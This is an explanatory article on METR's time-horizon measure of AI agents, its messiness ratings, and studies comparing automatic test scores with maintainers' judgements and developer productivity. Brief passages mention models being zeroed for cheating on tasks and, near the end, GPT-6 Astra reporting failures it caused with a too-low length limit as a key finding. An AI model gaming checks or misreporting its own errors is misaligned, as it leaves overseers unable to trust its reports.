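# Task Messiness and Whether AI Agent Benchmark Trends Hold for Real Work

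## How does METR measure a time horizon?

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Its best-known measurement is of agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools, such as a command line, and so can carry out tasks in many steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) examines how long a task an agent can finish, based on the time a skilled person needs for the same task. METR released the paper in March 2025 and later added "Software" to its title.

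Benchmarks usually score a model by the percentage of problems it solves. Within a year or two, the newest models solve nearly all of them, and the benchmark no longer separates those models. It is also hard to find one test that suits models from both 2019 and 2025. Measuring tasks by how long they take a person provides a common scale. Kwa and colleagues found that, on this scale, the length of tasks the best models could do had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend continued, then around mid-2029 agents would be able to do software tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours).

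That forecast carries over to the economy only if agents improve as fast on real work as they do on METR's test tasks. This is a question of external validity, meaning whether a result on test tasks holds outside the test. METR ran three further experiments on somewhat more realistic tasks and saw little sign of slower progress, but could not rule out that progress is meaningfully slower on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

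### The tasks and the people who timed them

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. The largest, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the agent has to work out conversion rules from example files and write a Python script that converts data from one format to another. In an eight-hour task, it has to write custom code for a graphics processor, with the goal of making a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster.

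RE-Bench supplied seven harder problems in machine-learning research, and METR counts each as an eight-hour task. In one, the agent gets a language model with scrambled embeddings (the table of numbers that represents its vocabulary) and must recover as much of the model's performance as it can.

METR wrote Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) for the paper. It consists of 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four file names is most likely to contain a password. METR included these short tasks to measure older models. GPT-3 scored zero on HCAST and RE-Bench, so without SWAA the trend line would have started later.

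METR got its human times from baseliners, skilled people it paid to do the tasks while being timed. They had about five years' experience on average and mostly worked in the same computer environment as the agents, with bonuses for success and for speed. For SWAA, where a delay of one second matters, METR instead timed its own employees through a special web page. The paper draws on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

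Only successful attempts count towards a task's length. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues excluded the failures because many had causes unrelated to how hard the task is for a machine. Many baseliners lacked the right expertise or got bored, and the pay scheme encouraged them to give up early and move on to something they could finish. But the researchers concede that excluding failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded.

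The agents attempt each task about eight times. A program grades the results without human judgement, which is called automatic scoring. Some tasks yield a partial score, which METR converts to a pass or a fail. In HCAST, the pass mark is the target score that the baseliners also had to reach. In RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### The formula

METR now has, for every agent, a list of tasks with their human times and the agent's success rate on each. It fits a curve to that list:

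success = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The parameters h and β describe the agent. METR picks the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half. So h, the time horizon, is the human completion time of tasks at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly predicted success falls as tasks get longer.

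OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the paper. Kwa and colleagues also computed horizons for 80% success, which were four to six times shorter than those for 50%. If the factor is five, o3's 80% horizon is 22 minutes. For σ to equal 0.8 at that length, β(ln 110 − ln 22) must equal ln 4, or about 1.386. Since ln 110 − ln 22 is ln 5, or about 1.609, β ≈ 1.386 / 1.609 ≈ 0.86. Alexander Barry, writing for METR (2026), gives the general rule that the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

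We can use β to predict the agent's success rate at any task length. For an eight-hour task, ln 110 − ln 480 is about −1.47. Multiplying by 0.86 gives −1.27, and σ(−1.27) is about 0.22. The agent should therefore succeed in 80% of attempts at 22-minute tasks, 50% at 110-minute tasks (its time horizon) and 22% at eight-hour tasks, so its success rate falls fairly gradually as tasks get longer.

The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to the questions and answers on METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A time horizon also doesn't guarantee how an agent will do on a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes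 and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length evidently decides many of these outcomes.

The human times also come from baseliners who lack context, the knowledge of a project that its regular staff have but the task description does not give. Regular staff can be many times faster. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, also warned in a January 2026 note for METR that some tasks are worth delegating to a machine only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a 50% horizon is of little use for judging those.

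### The original trend and the larger suite

METR plots each leading model's horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against the model's release date and fits a straight line through the points. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. From GPT-2 to o3, released in spring 2025, the line gives a doubling time for the best models' horizon of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at 80% success doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of this line more than any single point on it. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too high together, and the slope barely changes.

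Those figures predate January 2026, when METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, because the latest models could already do most of the old tasks. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, dropped 15 and revised another 53. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. The horizons of two early GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shrank from 165 days to 131. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. That is reasonable, but it means that the measured pace of progress depends partly on which tasks are in the suite.

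The measurements are weaker for long tasks because METR had successful human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the others. By May 2026, METR had added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since published newer measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### How the tasks differ from real ones

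Kwa and colleagues say that their tasks are "systematically different from real tasks". A program has to be able to score every task, which restricts the form an answer can take and leaves little room for open-ended problems or for judgement about what is worth doing. No task involves other agents to coordinate with or compete against, and very few require the agent to ration a scarce resource.

Single mistakes also seldom do much harm, partly because METR wanted to keep down the cost of human attempts. METR contrasts this with chess, where one blunder can greatly reduce the chance of winning. Finally, hardly anything in the test environment changes unless the agent changes it, whereas real work often goes on while other things are changing. METR drew on these five differences for the 16 "messiness" factors it then used to rate its tasks.

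The trend can still be useful for forecasting if agents do worse on realistic tasks, because this would delay the forecast date much less than slower improvement would. Kwa and colleagues calculate the effect of each for o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, agents would reach one-month tasks about 4.8 years after o1's release. If horizons on real work are half as long, that date moves back by one doubling, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time on real work is twice as long, it moves back by 4.8 years.

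### How firm the number is

Time horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. METR estimated a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the original task suite, with a 95% interval from one hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In his note for METR, Kwa writes that he does not know whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

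Barry attributes most of this uncertainty to the small number of tasks, but the shape of the fitted curve matters too. In his analysis for METR, he altered the data for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. METR's formula assigns almost no probability to failure on a very short task, so a few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. The human times are noisy as well. Barry estimates that 80% of single attempts lie within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four.

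In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) doubt that a given multiple of human time always means the same amount of progress. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The two Berkeley statisticians instead used the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and fitted a flexible curve relating this difficulty to human time. The curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

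The new curve predicts results on unseen tasks better than METR's. The improvement is mainly for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also computed an ability score for each model without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, those scores fall almost exactly on METR's plotted points, so METR's chart may be a good record of relative ability even where its values in minutes are inaccurate.

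*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late November 2026, tested the human times more directly by carrying their uncertainty through to the final results. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two baseliners would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

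ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that could affect the doubling time. METR may have had stronger baseliners on its harder tasks. If so, those tasks look shorter than they would if the same people had done every task, recent models' time horizons are underestimated, and the true doubling time is shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle this.

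## How was messiness rated, and what did the ratings show?

Task length leaves many of an agent's successes and failures unexplained. Kwa and colleagues found that when one model did worse on a task than the task's length predicted, other models tended to do worse on it too. Performance relative to this prediction had a correlation of 0.38 between models. Some tasks therefore have a property other than length that makes them hard for AI models in general.

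Contractors who read the agents' transcripts gave METR an idea of what it might be. Agents did badly when they had no easy way to check an answer. They also tended to act first and look for information later. In one task they had to use an unfamiliar programming interface, and the instructions mentioned that its documentation was on the computer. The agents typically guessed the commands and opened the documentation only after an error. In a security exercise with a file in an unknown encoding, even the best models tried one encoding after another instead of running the standard command that identifies the encoding.

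METR's word for such tasks is "messy". To test the impression, the researchers turned it into a score.

### The 16 factors

Two contractors and one METR researcher labelled the tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench, but not the single-step SWAA tasks, marking whether each of 16 factors was present. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present, from 0 to 16. The researchers chose factors they expected to distinguish hard real-world tasks from their own tasks and to affect how well agents perform.

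The table lists all 16, in groups that are for convenience and are not METR's. Its last column scores a sample task, discussed below.

| Group | Factor | A task has it if … | Sample task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Real-life source | it comes from real work and METR has not simplified it | no |
| Costly mistakes | Limited resource | success depends on careful use of something the agent cannot replenish | yes |
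| | Hard to reset | the agent cannot easily get back to the starting state | yes |
| | Irreversible mistakes | a weaker but qualified person could easily do lasting damage early on | yes |
| | Exploited weaknesses | an opponent takes advantage of whatever the agent does badly | no |
| Changing surroundings | Dynamic environment | things that matter change even when the agent does nothing | no |
| | Difficult counterfactuals | the agent cannot easily tell its own effects from other causes | no |
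| | Real-time coordination | the agent must work with others live or manage several processes at once | no |
| Unclear success | Not purely automatic scoring | a program alone does not settle the score | no |
| | Implicit generalisability | the result must also serve a purpose that the instructions only imply | no |
| | Unstated scoring | missing information about scoring leaves the agent unsure what to aim for | no |
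| | No means of checking | the task gives the agent no way to check its answer along the way | yes |
| Unfamiliar problems | Information seeking | the agent must find out things it could not know beforehand | yes |
| | Novel situation | an unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty | yes |
| Changing itself | Self-modification | the agent must alter part of itself or make itself a new tool | no |
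| | Self-improvement | the agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks | no |

Several of the full definitions are stricter than these short versions. A task has a real-life source only if it comes from a real problem or represents a complete piece of real work, and METR has not deliberately cut it down to an easier part. For irreversible mistakes, the rater imagines someone with a background in the field who is at the 20th percentile of ability. The factor is present if that person would have more than a 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of their working time that permanently lowers the score they could reach.

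METR's example of difficult counterfactuals is an agent tuning a distributed computing system. The system sometimes has cascading slowdowns, which the agent's instructions leave out. If a slowdown follows one of the agent's changes, the cause could be the change, a heavier load or chance.

A task has implicit generalisability if a useless solution could meet its stated requirements and the scoring checks for such solutions, either automatically or through human review. One example of a useless solution is a small language model that scores well but takes a minute to produce each token.

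A task involves a novel situation if an unusual constraint or property makes it much harder or less routine. None of the 16 factors, including this one, covers whether a task needs a new idea. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on LessWrong, therefore objects to METR's description of the factors as representative, arguing that real problems often require novel thoughts.

The sample task is modelled on "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", two tasks in the suite that were among the hardest for models relative to their length. The agent has to work out a hidden function by trying inputs and seeing the outputs. If it gets a fixed number of tries, the marks in the table add up to six. These marks are an illustration, not METR's own rating.

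Some of these marks are easy to give because METR's definitions list a limited number of queries and the probing of a novel system as examples. Others depend on the rater's judgment. For example, whether wasted tries count as an irreversible mistake depends on how careless the rater expects the weaker person to be. Four of the six marks (limited resource, hard to reset, irreversible mistakes and novel situation) come from one rule, that tries are scarce, so the sum can count one feature of a task several times. Two tasks with the same score may also have little in common.

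### Messier tasks have lower success rates

The mean messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. For comparison, Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

The researchers then compared each task's messiness score with its excess success rate, which is how far success on the task lies above or below what its length predicts. The paper defines this rate in two ways. For the messiness plot, it is the observed rate minus the predicted rate, in percentage points, so a success rate of 40% where the formula predicts 50% counts as −10 points. For the correlations between models, the researchers divide that difference by the predicted rate, which gives −20% in the same example.

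On HCAST tasks, each additional messiness factor is associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower, relative to what task length predicts (slope −0.081). R² is 0.251, so the messiness score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in excess success between tasks. For o3, using the slope β of 0.86 calculated earlier, METR's formula predicts a drop of about this size, from 50% to 42%, when a task becomes about one and a half times as long.

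The line can't be extended far enough to estimate how agents would do on real work. A research paper with a messiness score of 9 is 5.8 points messier than the mean task, and one with a score of 15 is 11.8 points messier. At 8.1 percentage points per point of messiness, the success rate would drop by 47 to 96 percentage points. A success rate cannot fall below zero, so the upper figure is impossible for any task that agents would otherwise complete less than 96% of the time. The true relationship must flatten somewhere, but no task scored above 8, so there are no data to show where. METR describes the straight line as a rough approximation for conveying the size of the effect.

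### Progress was similar in both halves

Agents could do worse on messy tasks and still improve on them just as fast, so Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half and tracked success rates on each over time. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no sign that progress on the messier half was much slower or had plateaued.

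This is the main evidence from the ratings that the time-horizon trend might carry over to messier work, but it compares success rates, not doubling times. Equal gains in percentage points can correspond to somewhat different growth in time horizons. As a made-up example, suppose success rose from 10% to 50% in one half of the tasks and from 40% to 80% in the other. For a single task length and a slope of 0.86, METR's formula turns the first gain into 3.7 doublings and the second into 3.0. A modest difference in doubling time, in either direction, could therefore easily go unnoticed when gains in success rates are described as "similar".

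A more serious problem is that the comparison includes few very messy tasks. Messier tasks tend to be longer, and the suite has very few short tasks with high messiness scores, so the messier half of the tasks under an hour must consist mostly of slightly messy ones. The 40-point result shows that agents improved about equally on clean tasks and slightly messy ones. There is no comparable figure for long, very messy tasks.

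In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Kwa acknowledges that there is too little data for some subset analyses because the team did only the work needed for the main result.

### Weaknesses of the ratings

Kwa and colleagues say their factors are "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models". They picked factors they thought mattered for model performance, all of which should make a task harder. The link between messiness and failure may therefore look stronger than it should. The researchers also expect adjustments based on the messiness score to work less well for models released long before or long after their analysis. But this selection makes the finding about trends a little more convincing. If the factors describe what early-2025 models were still bad at, the messier half of the tasks should show less progress up to that date, but the analysis did not find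 this.

The connection between messiness and length biases the estimate in the opposite direction, probably making the effect of messiness look too small. METR first fits success to length alone, then compares the remaining variation in success with messiness. If long tasks are also messy, the length curve already includes part of the effect of messiness. We can't tell from the published slope which bias is larger. The same connection affects time horizons. Barry warns in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that the results depend heavily on which types of task happen to be common at a given length.

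Some factors, such as scarce resources and changing surroundings, hardly occur in the suite because they represent the differences from real work described earlier. The ratings contain little information about these factors, so the measured effect must come mostly from the others.

People also disagree about what is messy. David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, said in a podcast interview that he considers subjectivity the biggest problem with measures of this kind (Filan, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*). One of his colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because they all come with clear instructions and an algorithm that scores the result. In real work, Rein said, much of the challenge is finding out what you should be doing.

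METR also made a task messier on purpose. In the original version, the agent searches nested folders of research papers to answer a question such as how many tasks the best agent completed "according to the AR report". For the messier version, the researchers replaced the folder names with random numbers and the file names with meaningless ones such as "final", and removed the report's name from the question. They ran agents about a hundred times across the two versions and timed people on both.

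People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. With o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a slope like o3's, METR's formula predicts a fall from about 60% to 43%. The transcripts suggest that o1 did better because the new version left out the phrase "AR report". In the original version, o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and then guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more broadly and found the right file more often.

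The experiment covered only one task, and if the runs were divided evenly, a rise of 16 points could be chance. It is much less likely that the true effect was a fall of the predicted size. The experiment also changed two things at once, scrambling the files and removing a misleading clue. Still, it shows that a change that makes a task much harder for people can leave it no harder for an agent, or even make it easier. A rater who relies on human intuition about difficulty could easily misrate such a task.

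A later analysis, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* (LessWrong, 2026), had little success in finding the properties that make tasks hard for agents. GPT-5.4 explored each HCAST and RE-Bench task and graded it on about 25 mostly yes-or-no factors. Many are rough opposites of METR's messiness factors, such as whether the agent can check its score with little effort or recover from any mistake. Others are new, including whether the task can be solved without novel ideas. The analysis compared the grades with the gap between observed and predicted success for four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

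Three factors the author had chosen in advance as most promising had small effects, and one of those effects was opposite to the expected direction. Only one factor in the wider set, whether known approaches are enough to solve the task, helped predict success in the expected direction. It was barely significant, and only on one of three statistical measures.

The analysis tested factors one by one and did not use METR's summed score, so it doesn't directly contradict the 2025 result. Its findings would make sense if METR's factors described the weaknesses of early-2025 models and newer models have different ones. But the grades may have been too crude. The author also blames noise in the human times, the narrow range of tasks, and a rule that gives a model zero when it cheats, even on tasks it could have solved honestly.

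### Should the messier half have been the headline?

Nathan Witkin's essay *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, argues that METR publicised the wrong result. No model in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin considers this half more realistic because METR itself says that messiness captures differences between its tasks and hard real-world ones. He sees a strong case for treating the success rates on these tasks as the main finding, and thinks they would have attracted far less attention than the time-horizon graph.

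However, the 30% success rate on the messier half is low partly because messier tasks are longer. Adding more eight-hour tasks to that half would lower the percentage even if the models stayed the same. The time horizon was designed to avoid this problem by reporting success in relation to task length. A fair version of Witkin's headline would use a separate time horizon for messy tasks, but the suite probably has too few short messy tasks to estimate one well.

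Witkin's headline would also have left out the rate of improvement, which was similar in both halves and matters much more for forecasts than the level of performance. His answer to those who defend the trend is mainly that specialists might do METR's long tasks much faster than its baseliners did, in which case the true doubling time would be longer. This hardly affects the comparison between the halves, which counts successes and uses human times only to separate tasks under an hour from the rest.

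Witkin's worry about leaked answers is more relevant. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the paper. Eleven of those have public tasks and solutions, and another ten have public tasks without public solutions. If models had memorised more answers in one half than in the other, the two 40-point gains would not be comparable, but nobody has shown that this happened.

Witkin is right about the level of performance. METR's headline horizons come from tasks with a mean messiness score of 3.2, and METR now says on its results page that these tasks are much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour. Anyone who applied o3's horizon of 110 minutes directly to a software engineer's working day would probably overestimate what the model could do. But 30% is not a good estimate for real work either, because it describes models released by spring 2025, on tasks that a program can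 score and that never exceed half the maximum messiness score.

The messiness data do not support Witkin's stronger claim, in the comments on Transformer, that the graph should not change anyone's views at all. The data are weak evidence about very messy work, but a gain of 40 points in both halves is still some evidence that agents were not improving only on the cleanest tasks. Rein told Filan that his best guess is that METR will keep using time horizons and adjust them with weightings or multiples for factors like these. To estimate such a multiple for something like a research paper, METR would need results on tasks far messier than any in its 2025 suite.

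## Does work that passes automatic tests hold up when people judge it?

A program scores every task in METR's 2025 suite, so the messiness ratings provide little evidence about work that a person has to approve. METR has studied such work more directly using pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code repository. A maintainer, who is responsible for the repository, reviews each one and either merges it into the code or asks for changes.

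### Issues from METR's own repository

Kwa and colleagues included a small trial of this kind in the time-horizon paper. They took five recent issues (reports of a bug or a missing feature) from an internal METR repository and split one in two, making six tasks. The issues were real work for METR's staff and had not been picked for being easy to score automatically. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, attempted each task at least five times.

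Maintainers then graded the results on a four-step scale. A change scored 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 if it had small blemishes but could go in anyway, and 1 if it could go in as it was. METR also has times and scores for outside contractors on four of the tasks:

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
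|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (slightly different version) | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0 |

The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers. The smallest ratio is for Issue 8, where the contractor's solution was not good enough to merge, so a finished solution would have taken longer.

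Kwa and colleagues found that the models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. For o1, a rough calculation using METR's formula, a horizon of 39 minutes and a slope like o3's predicts an average success rate of 80% on these four tasks from the maintainers' times and 33% from the contractors'. o1's average score was 43%.

The clearest case is Issue 11, which asks for simple comments in ten Python files and took a maintainer less than five minutes. o1 scored zero in all eight attempts, although its expected success rate on a task that short was about 85%. None of the roughly 30 runs across the three models fully succeeded.

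The likely reason is that the models lacked context. A maintainer who remembers earlier bugs can guess the cause of a new one, knows where to look in the code, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough fix. Maintainers can also write comments quickly because, unlike newcomers, they don't first have to work out what the code does.

A time horizon therefore reflects how long work takes an outsider more than how long it takes a regular employee. If the ratios from this trial held more widely, o3's horizon of 110 minutes would correspond to work that a maintainer finishes in 6 to 22 minutes. That conversion applies only to work within a larger project. METR designed its benchmark tasks to need little context, so an insider would have less of an advantage on them.

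The gap may also be smaller on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors on a few issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from open-source projects. Its annotators had estimated how long each issue would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. Four issues estimated at under 15 minutes took contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two estimated at one to four hours took two to three hours, within the estimate.

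All of this is based on only a few timings. Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the project's tools or had forgotten a statistical method, whereas the models knew both but had trouble with the wider codebase. The match between contractor times and model success could therefore be partly a coincidence, and it might not last as models get better at handling one kind of difficulty or the other.

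### Passing the tests without being finished

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic scoring with human review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' own maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them in a basic agent, without seeing the tests that came with the original human solutions.

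The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points, 95% interval). METR staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand, four that had passed the tests and 11 that had failed, and judged none of them ready to merge. The table shows the share of pull requests with each kind of fault.

| Fault | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
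| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every pull request had at least three of the five faults. Apart from incorrect core functionality, which the tests were meant to catch, the faults were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed. METR's reviewers estimated that the four passing pull requests would each need 26 minutes of repair on average, a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole task.

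The test results are about what the time horizon predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, which implies 44% success on 1.3-hour tasks if its success rate falls with task length much as o3's does. The prediction based on maintainers' times fits better here than in the internal trial. METR's description of the projects suggests this is because they are well documented and discussed in public, so an agent can find most of what a maintainer knows. The agent fell short here mainly on things the tests did not check.

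Zero out of 15 is still a harsh result to generalise from, because both projects are large and have stricter standards than much other software, and METR put little work into the agent's design and instructions. The reviewers were also not the projects' maintainers, and METR calls their repair times very rough.

### What maintainers would merge

In a larger study published in March, METR (2026) had maintainers themselves review AI-written patches (sets of code changes) for issues in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 issues from 12 projects, and a program scores each solution by running tests. Four maintainers of three of those projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. Five models wrote them, ranging from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

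The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

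Disagreement over finishing touches can't explain most of the gap between the models' test scores and the maintainers' judgments. The maintainers may have been fussy, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that were good enough in real life. But they also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. When METR applied this looser standard to the models' patches, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

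OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request can also be too strict, rejecting valid solutions because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change. To check for this, METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues.

The maintainers accepted many more patches than METR's reviewers had in 2025, partly because the job was easier. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault in all four passing pull requests from 2025. Most of the models were also newer.

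As with the messiness ratings, the evidence that there is a gap is much stronger than the evidence that it is growing. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Without GPT-5, which was not the leading model on the benchmark at its release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

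### Which faults could feedback or a better prompt fix?

When the maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests, their main reasons were poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the original problem. METR thinks better prompts and agent design could resolve many of the quality problems, such as code that ignores a project's standards. An agent can follow a style guide or run a formatting checker if someone tells it to. METR had already suggested in 2025 that project-specific instructions with good examples might help with missing documentation and tests.

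The other two faults are harder to prevent with a prompt, because people can't warn the agent about bugs they haven't noticed. Feedback would help more. Human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it, but the models had only one attempt, so METR does not present the results as a limit on what agents can do.

Newer models were also getting better at the parts of the work that tests miss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. But GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on quality, even though it passed the tests on a similar number of issues (61, against 60 for Opus 4 and 63 for Sonnet 4.5).

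### Does an agent's help save time?

Even faults that are easy to fix take up people's time through feedback and repairs. METR measured how AI tools affected overall working time in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%, according to a February update (METR, 2026).

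An agent can do well on a benchmark and badly in this trial because the two measure different things. SWE-bench Verified measures how often an agent resolves issues unaided, and the best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of them. The trial measured how long a person takes with the tool available, including time spent writing instructions, waiting, and checking and repairing the result.

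METR's 2025 comparison shows how an agent that never succeeds alone could still save time. None of the 15 pull requests was ready to merge. But they needed an estimated 42 minutes of repair on average, while the maintainers had taken about 78 minutes per issue. A developer who started from the agent's code would save time if all the other work on the issue took less than 36 minutes.

On short tasks, using an agent can take longer than doing the work by hand. In the internal trial, Kwa and colleagues found that maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to review an attempt, although easy issues were quicker. If an agent succeeds half the time on an issue that a maintainer can fix in five minutes, reviewing each attempt for 3.5 minutes and redoing the failures takes six minutes on average, one minute longer than working without the agent.

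The 19% slowdown is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year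 earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

Kwa (2026) bases his estimate on output instead of time. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output at the company. This assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. The maintainers' complaints about code quality are a reason to doubt this assumption, though they concern older models and unrevised patches. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

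### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI has tested newer models on a wider range of work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a first round in October, in which people graded AI output by the standards they would apply to a colleague's work. The round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch would be willing to automate a task if a model met 100% of its criteria.

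The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on response length that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues caution that a score of 65% doesn't mean the work is 65% done, because the models may have met the easier criteria.

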